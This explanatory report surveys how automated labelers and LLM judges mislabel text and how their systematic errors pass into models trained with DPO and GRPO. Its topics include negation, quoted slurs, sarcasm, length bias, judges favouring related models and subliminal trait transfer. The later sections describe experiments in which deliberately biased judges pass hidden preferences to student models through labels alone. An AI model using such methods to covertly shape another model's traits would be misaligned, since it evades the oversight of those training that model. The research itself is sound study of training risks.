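Recent language models still make basic errors with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then the same questions with a negation added. A model that has just answered "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid" again to "What is not the capital of Spain?", although any other city would be a reasonable answer. The researchers built 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

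These figures cover only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On average across the benchmarks, the share of negated questions to which a model repeated its original answer ranged from 37.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B, the best result, to 71.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent.

The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident of it. To explain this, Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of them and found that a negation weakens the model's retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative, such as "Paris". The model still gives the original answer if support for it is strong enough.

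These error rates don't carry over directly to labeling. A labeler reading "No immigrant deserves to die" only has to choose between two labels, not think of an alternative answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also an odd question, and some of the repeated answers may come from models treating "not" as a mistake. The results are still a reason to suspect that negation is hardest to process when the un-negated version has an obvious answer. If the same happens in labeling, the sentences most likely to be mislabeled would be those that negate the most blatant hate, but the study did not test this.

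The closest parallel to the study's questions is a negated instruction to the judge, such as "Which response does not help the user commit a crime?" To answer correctly, the judge has to reject the response most closely associated with the rest of the wording. It may be safer to ask which response does help and have a script reverse the answer. A builder can check whether the negation matters by asking both versions about the same pairs. When exactly one response in a pair helps, the judge should choose a different response for each version.

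Negation may also be too rare to cause many errors in practice. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted a sample of 928 false positives by apparent cause. Negation accounted for at most 5 percent of the sampled false positives from any service, and for none from three of the five. This is compatible with HateCheck's results, because HateCheck measures how often a labeler fails on sentences that contain a negation, while the audit's figure also depends on how many such sentences its data contained. A builder needs to know both the failure rate from minimal pairs and how common the construction is in the data to be labeled.

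### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Reported speech is a kind of mention, because the speaker repeats someone's words without necessarily agreeing with them.

In alignment training data, users and models often quote harmful language in order to discuss it. A user might paste in a threatening message and ask for advice, or a response might quote an insult to explain why it is offensive. "I'll burn your house down" is a threat on its own, but a user who writes "My neighbor wrote, 'I'll burn your house down.' Should I call the police?" is asking for help, and a policy model should answer.

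A rule could ignore everything inside quotation marks, but people often omit the marks in informal writing. The rule would also miss "My grandfather used to say, 'Immigrants are scum,' and he was right", where the writer endorses the quotation. A rule that looks for verbs such as "said" or "claims" has the same weakness, because those verbs indicate reported speech but not what the writer thinks of it.

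Judges can miss the distinction too, as did the one that blamed AI agents for reporting their teammates' mistakes. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false claims. Counterspeech often repeats part of what it opposes. In the paper's pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words that both shared averaged between three and four words.

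They tested several systems on hateful statements and on expert-written replies to them. The table shows four of these systems, all of which are now old.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly labeled hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (identity attack score) | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

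GPT-4 did best on both measures, though its false positive rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. On a separate set of replies to misinformation, it wrongly labeled 10.2 percent as misinformation.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it labeled the text harmful 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it made the distinction correctly. This suggests that confusing use with mention contributes to the labeling errors, although some texts may be harder to classify in both tasks.

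Quotation marks didn't help the models. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly labeled 25 percent of those with quotation marks, compared with 9.8 percent of those without. The researchers had expected this, because people tend to put the most severe language in quotation marks. A labeler that reacts to severe words will therefore do worst on the texts that show most clearly that the writer is mentioning those words rather than using them.

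They tested a longer prompt as a remedy. It defined the use-mention distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and instructed the model to reason about use and mention before choosing a label. With this prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80 to 77.6 percent. The examples alone lowered the false positive rate to 5 percent, and the definition and instruction together, without the examples, lowered it to 5.4 percent.

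The longer prompt may be worth the small loss in detection, depending on how common hate and counterspeech are in the data. At these rates, in a dataset with 1,000 hateful statements and 100 replies that denounce hate, it would prevent about seven false alarms and cause about 24 more misses. With 100 hateful statements and 1,000 such replies, it would prevent about 73 false alarms and cause two or three more misses. A newer judge may also have a lower error rate to begin with and improve less, so the prompt is worth testing on the judge that will do the labeling.

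### Group names as warning signs

Counterspeech nearly always names the group it defends, and naming the group can itself cause errors. In the study of counterspeech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of replies defending Jewish people but only 0.8 percent of those defending migrants.

Hartmann and colleagues found similar behavior in the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and in Perspective. To find which words influenced a score, they masked words in misclassified texts and recorded how the score changed. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements about social groups, "gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the words that contributed most to false positives from OpenAI's service. For Google's service, group names made up 26 of the 50 most influential words. That service labeled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, although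 only 200 of the 400 were.

The services flagged some neutral statements because they contained a group name, much as a keyword list of group names would. These statements made up 6 to 27 percent of the false positives in the coded sample, depending on the service. Counterspeech made up another 6 to 9 percent.

The services also missed hate that contained no obvious keyword. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed the services toward a "harmless" label, even when the sentence as a whole was insulting.

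Training data is one likely source of this behavior. Hartmann and colleagues found that in HateXplain, a collection of labeled social media posts, 85 percent of sentences containing neutral names for marginalized groups were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating the names as evidence of hate speech. The companies don't disclose enough about their training data to show whether this happened in their services.

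An influential word is harder to remove from a classifier than from a keyword list. The researchers needed more than a million queries to find these words and had no way to delete them.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them as a term of pride or affection, so its meaning can depend on who is speaking. HateCheck's results suggest that the older systems often gave a slur the same label however it was used. One BERT classifier, for example, correctly labeled 89.5 percent of the reclaimed uses of one slur but none of the reclaimed uses of three others.

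In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether language models do better. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. The systems included four general models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four built for moderation. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

No system agreed closely with the annotators' majority vote on any of the three slurs. Cohen's kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed within Black communities, where nearly every system's kappa was below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance. A labeler that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

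WildGuard labeled every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it to check chatbot requests and responses, so posts not addressed to a chatbot are an unusual input. The result still matters to builders who might run such a classifier over scraped text.

Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" helped some models and hurt others. Most of the label changes were corrections for Gemma 2 but errors for Llama 3 and WildChat. Words from the definitions also appeared in the models' written explanations for both labels, including "reclamatory" in explanations of why a post was derogatory. The models were repeating the guideline's vocabulary without necessarily applying the guideline better.

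Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy given to ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to a general drop in how often the model suspected a violation, which explains part of the gain. But in their results, the average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the added sentence may also have helped the model tell them apart a little.

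The human labels also depend on information missing from the text. Annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, but the same post from an outsider might deserve the opposite label. A builder who has no information about authors could reasonably have the labeler abstain on such posts.

### Sarcasm

A word list that treats "great job" as a sign of approval labels both "Great job, you fixed my thesis" and "Great job, you deleted my thesis" as praise, although the second is a complaint. A developer who collects user feedback this way would reward the response that deleted the thesis. Recognizing the sarcasm takes knowledge of the world, in this case that people don't want to lose their theses.

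Sarcasm can also hide hate. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) describe an entry on a Turkish discussion site, posted under a title about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians. The entry pretends to defend the refugees by asking whether people tired from war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. It contains no slur or insult, but the annotators labeled it hateful sarcasm.

SarcasTraps has 479 entries from the site Ekşi Sözlük about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees. Three native speakers, two of whom were the researchers themselves, labeled each entry for hate and, separately, for sarcasm. They had to work out what a sarcastic entry really meant before deciding whether it was hateful. Before any discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm.

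| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 154 | 124 |
| Sarcastic | 94 | 107 |

The researchers tested four classifiers, made by fine-tuning two small models (BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa) on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B with a definition of hate speech and no examples. All the figures below are for detecting hate.

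| Labeler | Precision, not sarcastic | Precision, sarcastic | Recall, not sarcastic | Recall, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 0.871 | 0.692 | 0.787 | 0.372 |
| BERTurk (Mayda) | 0.838 | 0.604 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 0.898 | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.294 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 0.854 | 0.509 | 0.655 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.826 | 0.566 | 0.987 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.526 | 0.981 | 0.755 |

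The fine-tuned classifiers lost about half their recall on sarcastic entries. All four missed the same 41 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries, often because the hostility was expressed as mock praise or an implied threat. The prompted models still caught most of the hate, but they also flagged a lot of harmless sarcasm. According to the published figures, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 32 of the 124 harmless literal entries (26 percent) and 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries (55 percent). Metin and Keküllüoğlu report that many of the wrongly flagged entries were sarcastic political comments.

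Precision also fell for the fine-tuned classifiers, sometimes without a rise in the rate of false alarms. The two trained on SU-HS wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless entries whether or not the entries were sarcastic, roughly 15 percent for BERTurk and 9 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. Their precision fell because they caught much less of the sarcastic hate, so false alarms made up a larger share of what they flagged. A builder who looked only at precision could mistake missed hate for over-flagging.

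The choice of labeler therefore affects which errors enter the dataset. A fine-tuned classifier of this kind would label much sarcastic hate as harmless, while a prompted model would label much sarcastic criticism as hateful.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because these are real posts, not minimal pairs, and the sarcastic entries may also differ from the others in topic, length or tone. Rewriting each sarcastic entry as a plain statement with the same meaning would isolate the effect of sarcasm. Some of the false alarms may also come from differing definitions. The annotators looked for hostility or negative generalizations toward a group, while the prompt covered content that targets, demeans, threatens or encourages violence against people because of their identity.

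Models also have trouble labeling sarcasm itself. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for clips from television shows. GPT-4o scored 67.5 percent on macro-averaged F1, which gives the sarcastic and non-sarcastic classes equal weight. But it worked from transcripts, so like any text-only labeler, it lacked the facial expressions and tone of voice that some of the human labels relied on.

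GPT-4o and Llama 3 then labeled 11,024 passages from a podcast and disagreed on 2,884 of them. Their kappa, calculated from the published totals, was about 0.44. Two people reviewed the disputed passages, this time paying attention to the speakers' tone, and reached a kappa of 0.58 with each other. Nobody checked the passages on which the models agreed, so the final dataset may still contain errors that both models made.

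A sarcasm test therefore needs more human labels per item than a negation test. Almost everyone agrees on how to label "No immigrant deserves to die". A builder testing sarcasm will probably have to either discard many candidate pairs or keep the annotators' votes and score the labeler against them.

### Errors in the human labels

Human annotators can react to keywords too. Gligorić and colleagues cite work by Betty van Aken and others that found texts in human-labeled datasets marked as harmful although they only mentioned harmful language. Gligorić and colleagues point out that developers often collect such datasets by searching for keywords and then ask annotators whether a text "contains" hateful or disrespectful language. A text that quotes an insult to denounce it does contain the insult, so an annotator who takes the question literally will flag it. Asking annotators what the writer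 is doing with the words would avoid this.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) also found many questionable labels in BeaverTails, a widely used set of human safety labels for questions and answers. The paper presents a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. When the system's verdict differed from an existing label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with the system. They changed 14.67 percent of the labels in their BeaverTails sample.

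The published scores suggest that most of these changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". A version of ShieldGemma that rarely flagged anything matched 18 percent of the BeaverTails labels before the corrections and 33 percent afterward, a gain about as large as the share of labels changed. This is consistent with annotators having reacted to alarming topics or words, but doesn't prove that they did. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute many of the changes to differences between BeaverTails' definition of safety and the policies they applied. The reviewers had also seen the system's reasoning, which may have influenced them.

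If annotators flag denunciations because of the words quoted in them, a keyword list will match their labels better than a judge that classifies the sentences correctly. So when people check a set of minimal pairs, every case where they disagree with the intended answer is worth reading.

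## How labeling errors and grader biases reach the trained model

A labeler that mistakes a quoted insult for a direct one will usually repeat the mistake on similar texts. These repeated errors can do more harm in training than the same number of random errors, even though the labeler's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose response A is better than response B, and a labeler reverses the label at random with probability $e$, the same for every pair. Let $d = h(A) - h(B)$ be the policy model's current preference for A, where $h$ is the stand-in reward from DPO. A correct label pushes the model toward A with weight $\sigma(-d)$, and a reversed label pushes it toward B with weight $\sigma(d)$. Over many similar pairs, the average push toward A is

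$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-d) - e\,\sigma(d) = 1 - e - \sigma(d).$$

At the start of training, the margin $d$ is 0, so the push is 0.5 with perfect labels and $0.5(1-2e)$ when a fraction $e$ of them is reversed. If 20 percent are reversed, 60 percent of the push remains, still in the right direction. It reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, or $d \approx 1.39$, so the model learns the right order but the margin stops growing there, as it would with a soft label of 0.80.

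A builder who knows $e$ can correct for it. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss for each pair with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random reversals, the terms for the wrong order cancel and the ordinary loss on correct labels remains. The price is noisier training. With $e = 0.2$, the formula multiplies the loss for the given label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. As $e$ approaches 0.5, both multipliers grow without limit.

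The correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a reversed label. Suppose instead that users sometimes paste in a message containing a slur and ask how to report it. In each of these pairs, response A explains how and response B refuses, and the labeler always prefers B because of the slur. These pairs make up 200 of the 10,000 in the dataset, and all the other labels are correct. The table compares this dataset with one that has 200 errors placed at random.

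| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 200 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| Wrong labels on pairs that quote a slur | about 4 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Starting push toward A on those pairs (1 with perfect labels) | 0.96 | −1 |

Both labelers are 98 percent accurate, but when the errors are systematic, every label on a quoted slur trains the policy model to refuse. The other 9,800 pairs might indirectly teach it something about quotations, but nothing in the data directly contradicts the error. The robust loss makes this slightly worse. With $e = 0.02$, its first step pushes the model toward the refusal about 4 percent harder than ordinary DPO, because the formula treats these labels as probably correct.

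### Length, formatting and apologies

Judges make systematic errors of their own, and the best-known ones concern style. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. One dataset, a subset of the RM-Bench benchmark, pairs plain correct answers with longer, more heavily formatted wrong ones. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the right answer on this subset and on RewardBench, a more ordinary benchmark.

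| Judge | RewardBench | Plain correct answer against elaborate wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.5% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87.1% | 29.7% |

Harder questions may explain some of the drop, but difficulty alone would lower a judge's score only to about 50 percent, so Mistral's 29.7 percent suggests a preference for the elaborate answers. Testing these judges only on RewardBench would have shown little difference between Gemma 3 and Mistral, and none between Gemma 4 and Llama 4.

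*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports a similar failure on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The study tested 50 open-weight judges and averaged over both answer orders to cancel position bias. The judges matched the human label on an average of 45.6 percent of the adversarial pairs, while always choosing the shorter answer would have matched it on 79.9 percent. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the judges' median was 89 percent.

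The researchers then measured how these errors affect trained models. They used DPO to train two copies of a small policy model on LLMBar pairs, one with human labels and the other with labels from a 7-billion-parameter judge that was right about 53 percent of the time. On 80 held-out pairs, the model trained on the judge's labels matched the human preference 46.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the model trained on human labels matched it 82.5 percent of the time. With a larger policy model, the figures were 62.5 and 86.3 percent. On pairs from RewardBench 2, where the same judge did better, the gap was only about five points for the smaller model. The LLMBar pairs were built to mislead, so the judge's labels should do less harm on ordinary data.

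A preference for length can also show up in the labels of a finished dataset. In the data that Cao and colleagues collected, always choosing the more verbose response reproduces 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labeled by a language model, but only 27 percent of those in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness. The two datasets also contain different kinds of responses, so the labeling model's bias isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Either way, a policy model trained on Nectar could earn most of its reward by writing more.

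Apologies are a particular concern for safety labels. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 judges on which of two responses was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by as much as 98 percent. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant. A judge with this bias would prefer the apology in the Python example even if its rubric didn't include politeness. Training on its labels would reward the policy model for apologizing, whether or not the apology made a response safer.

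### Favor toward related models

Judges may also favor text from models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied cases where one model generates training data and a related model judges the students trained on it. The generator and judge could be the same model, members of one family, or a model and another derived from it. In each case, the judge tended to favor its related student.

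A judge model's bias toward its own family's style could also enter a preference dataset. If one model writes half the responses and another from the same family compares them with the rest, some of the labels will reward the familiar style, and the policy model will learn to imitate it. Unlike position bias, this error remains when the order of the responses is swapped, because the judge favors the same text in both orders. A builder can look for it by recording which model wrote each response and comparing each model's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human annotators.

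### Agreement among judges

In *JudgeProfile*, judges agreed with one another more often than they matched the datasets' reference labels, though builders often take agreement between judges as a sign that their labels are right. On average, judges agreed with one another on 74.0 percent of pairs and matched the reference labels on 66.5 percent, but the two averages cover different data. The paper's published counts for 19 of the judges allow a comparison on the same pairs, where two judges agreed 75.7 percent of the time and a judge matched the reference label 69.3 percent of the time.

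In the same counts, when one judge disagreed with the reference label, a second judge also disagreed with it about 60 percent of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be about 31 percent.

Shared bias is only one possible explanation for why judges disagree with the same reference labels. Good judges will all disagree with a label that is wrong, and some pairs are hard for every judge. The reference labels also come from a mix of people, language models and benchmark answer keys. The overlap in the judges' disagreements is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of shared bias.

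A better test also measures how well people agree with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five LLM judges. The table gives the average correlation between two raters, where 1 is perfect.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
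| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. If both groups were rating the same quality with only independent errors, a judge and a person should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357} \approx 0.36$ on linguistic acceptability. The actual correlation is 0.207, so the judges seem to share a standard that people don't share. The gap is much smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check.

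Mukherjee and colleagues also had judges choose between medical answers in three of these languages, a task closer to preference labeling. Cohen's kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between a judge and the human labels. These results may not hold for English, where judges were trained on far more text.

Averaging several people's ratings removes some of the noise, which also raises a judge's measured correlation with them. Comparing a judge with the average of three people, instead of with one person at a time, raises the correlation for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519. That is above the 0.474 between two people, so the judges would appear to beat human raters just because of the averaging.

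Other tasks give mixed results. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark covering grammar and translation, two judges correlated at about 0.83, and a judge and a person at about 0.65. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports much closer agreement with people on the stance a text takes. The median human rating correlated at 0.85 with the median of a panel of judges, and 95 percent of the ratings were within one point. Taking medians reduces noise on both sides, which helps the correlation, but the judges clearly tracked people well. Agreement among judges is stronger evidence where someone has already checked that judges who agree with each other also tend to agree with people.

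To examine why judges disagree, Cao and colleagues also had each judge compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. Even when two judges chose different responses overall, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, although all 19 rated the same answer as more specific. The judges seem to weigh attributes differently. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

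However, the 85.9 percent agreement covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Without that filter, and with a single reading, judges agreed on 76.5 percent of attribute comparisons and 76.7 percent of overall choices, so the attributes had no advantage. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most, including factual accuracy.

### Hidden traits in preference labels

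A bias toward length is visible in the text, but labels may also pass on a trait with no apparent connection to the responses' content. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" found that a model trained on number lists from another model could pick up that model's favorite animal, although the lists never mentioned animals. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked whether labels could have this effect when the model being trained writes all the text itself.

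Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no special instructions. It wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy of the same model acted as the judge, but in the main experiment it never gave a verdict. The researchers instead calculated how probable each continuation $y$ was for the judge under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one telling it that it loved a certain animal. The score was the difference:

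$$\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{animal}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral}).$$

The continuation with the highest score became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Suppose one list has a log-probability of −40.0 under the neutral instructions and −39.5 under the cat instructions, for a score of 0.5. Another has −38.0 and −38.4, for a score of −0.4. The first list is preferred, although it is less probable under both sets of instructions, because the score measures only the change in log-probability.

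Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the same pairs with every label swapped. They then asked both students multiple-choice questions about their favorite animal.

| Judge's animal | Shift between normal and swapped labels | Questions where the normally trained student favored the animal more |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | 13.24 | 96% |
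| Panda | 1.36 | 52% |

The paper doesn't give a unit for the shift, so the last column is easier to interpret. Labels alone clearly moved the student's preference for cats and lions, but the result for pandas is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A second round of DPO, in which the trained students wrote new lists, gave smaller shifts for all three animals. The effect grew in the second round only with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred lists alone and had a weaker effect in the first round.

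The scoring rule is very different from ordinary labeling, and no builder would use it by accident. It subtracts the judge's normal behavior, leaving only what the animal instructions changed, and then picks the most extreme pair out of five.

In a further experiment, the judge chose which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". The trait mostly failed to transfer as intended. When the judge had only the animal instructions, the normally trained student favored the animal more than the swapped student did on 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas. The cat result is a consistent difference in the wrong direction, although Magistrali and colleagues describe the results as showing no significant separation. On most questions, both cat students also favored cats more than a control model trained on a neutral judge's labels did, so something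 other than the intended preference was affecting the results. When the judge was also fine-tuned to love the animal, the figures rose to 84 percent for lions and 62 percent for pandas, but the figure for cats was only 2 percent.

### Hidden traits in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the subtraction and tested a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the student writes a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this study, and a judge scores each one. Training then uses the standardized score

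$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely.

Two small student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each student's judge was its own original model, instructed or fine-tuned to have a favorite animal. A list's score was the log-likelihood the judge assigned to it.

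Training changes a student's preferences for many reasons, so Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs. Both runs started from the same weights and prompts, but one judge loved, for example, sloths and the other lemurs. Let $B$ be the student's log-probability of naming sloths minus that of naming lemurs, averaged over 40 test items, and let $\Delta B$ be its change during training. The measure of transfer was

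$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big).$$

A positive value means that the students moved toward their own judges' animals. The experiment had 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of building the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two settings because the student's lists broke the format rules too often. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5 percent false discovery rate, a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5 percent of reported findings. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

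The effects are very small. An $S$ of 0.035 means the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the runs by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would be split 51.7 to 48.3 percent. In the setting with the largest effect, the factor was about 1.18.

A difference this small rarely changes a student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, by less than one percentage point on their measure. Neither shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and one occurred in a setting where transfer had not been established.

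Still, there is good evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two settings, the researchers scored each list with both judges and trained on the average, which removed only the difference between them. The student still changed as much overall, but the transfer disappeared. Replacing the eight scores with their ranks had no detectable effect, so the order of the responses was enough to transfer the trait.

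Simple patterns in the judges' preferences also help explain the "subliminal" signal. With invented words, the judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal instruction gave the judge a slight bias toward larger or smaller values. Much of this came from the mere presence of the animal's name in the instructions. When the researchers told judges to hate the animal, the student still moved toward it in three of six settings, compared with five of six when they told judges to love it.

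Kim and Choi then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and found transfer in six of 12 settings at the end of training, though in two of those the student moved away from the judge's trait. The choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most about one percentage point. Harshness produced the largest transfer, but the student still wrote only meaningless lists.

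Neither study shows that an ordinary judge passes on hidden traits to an ordinary policy model. Both used small models, deliberately biased judges and text with no real quality to assess, so nothing competed with the hidden preference. In normal labeling, a judge compares useful and useless answers, and that difference should account for most labels. Both main experiments also relied on the judge's likelihoods, which register slight preferences over every word, whereas a verdict records only which response won. In Kim and Choi's study, a judge's scores were almost identical to the student's own likelihoods, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. Most of the reward therefore pushed the student toward its own most typical text, which is an extreme case of a judge favoring its own style.

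### Changing or combining judges

Using a judge from a different model family should help against favoritism and hidden traits. When Kim and Choi had the Qwen model judge the Llama student and the Llama model judge the Qwen student, transfer was not established in any setting. Nor was it established in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of them from the student's own family. These judges' scores still showed the animal bias, but they favored different lists than the student's own model did. The tests may have missed small effects, but pooled over all settings, transfer was clearly stronger from the student's own model than from the other family.

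Using a judge from a different model family helps much less against a preference for length. The 50 judges that did badly on LLMBar came from 21 model families, and 72 percent of the judges scored below chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a pattern in one judge's internal activity that represented length, and adding it to a different judge changed that judge's scores too.

Panels have the same limitation. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10 percent. If instead all three are wrong together on 10 percent of pairs because the worse answer is longer, and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 13 percent. Adding more judges with the same bias can't bring this below 10 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger ensembles converged on the judges' common standard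 instead of the human one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, panels were more robust than single judges, but even the best panel remained sensitive to superficial wording.

A panel of judges is most useful when they make different mistakes. A builder can check this by comparing their labels with reference labels and counting how often the judges are wrong on the same examples, since their average accuracy doesn't show it.

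Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's 87 attribute comparisons and used reference labels to fit new weights for combining them. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. A builder can also read the weights to see whether verbosity counts for or against a response.

Much of that gain came from one unusual dataset, which pairs a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. Accuracy on it rose from 65 to 94 percent, probably because the fitted weights could simply penalize elaborate answers. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, average accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Comparing all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 judge calls per pair, but in tests on four judges, the six most important attributes kept most of the gain with 12 calls.

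### Reading a judge's internal states

A judge may compute information that its verdict doesn't reflect. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from those numbers. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the probe matched the human label 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent for the judges' verdicts.

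A probe might only have learned that shorter answers win on this benchmark. Removing the influence of length and eight other surface features lowered its accuracy to 68.6 percent, so a large part of the original gain depended on those features. Accuracy was still well above the 50.7 percent obtained with shuffled labels, which means the activations contain some information about quality that the verdicts miss.

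The gain was also concentrated in benchmarks where length predicts the label. The table compares the 50 judges' average accuracy against human labels with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
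| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

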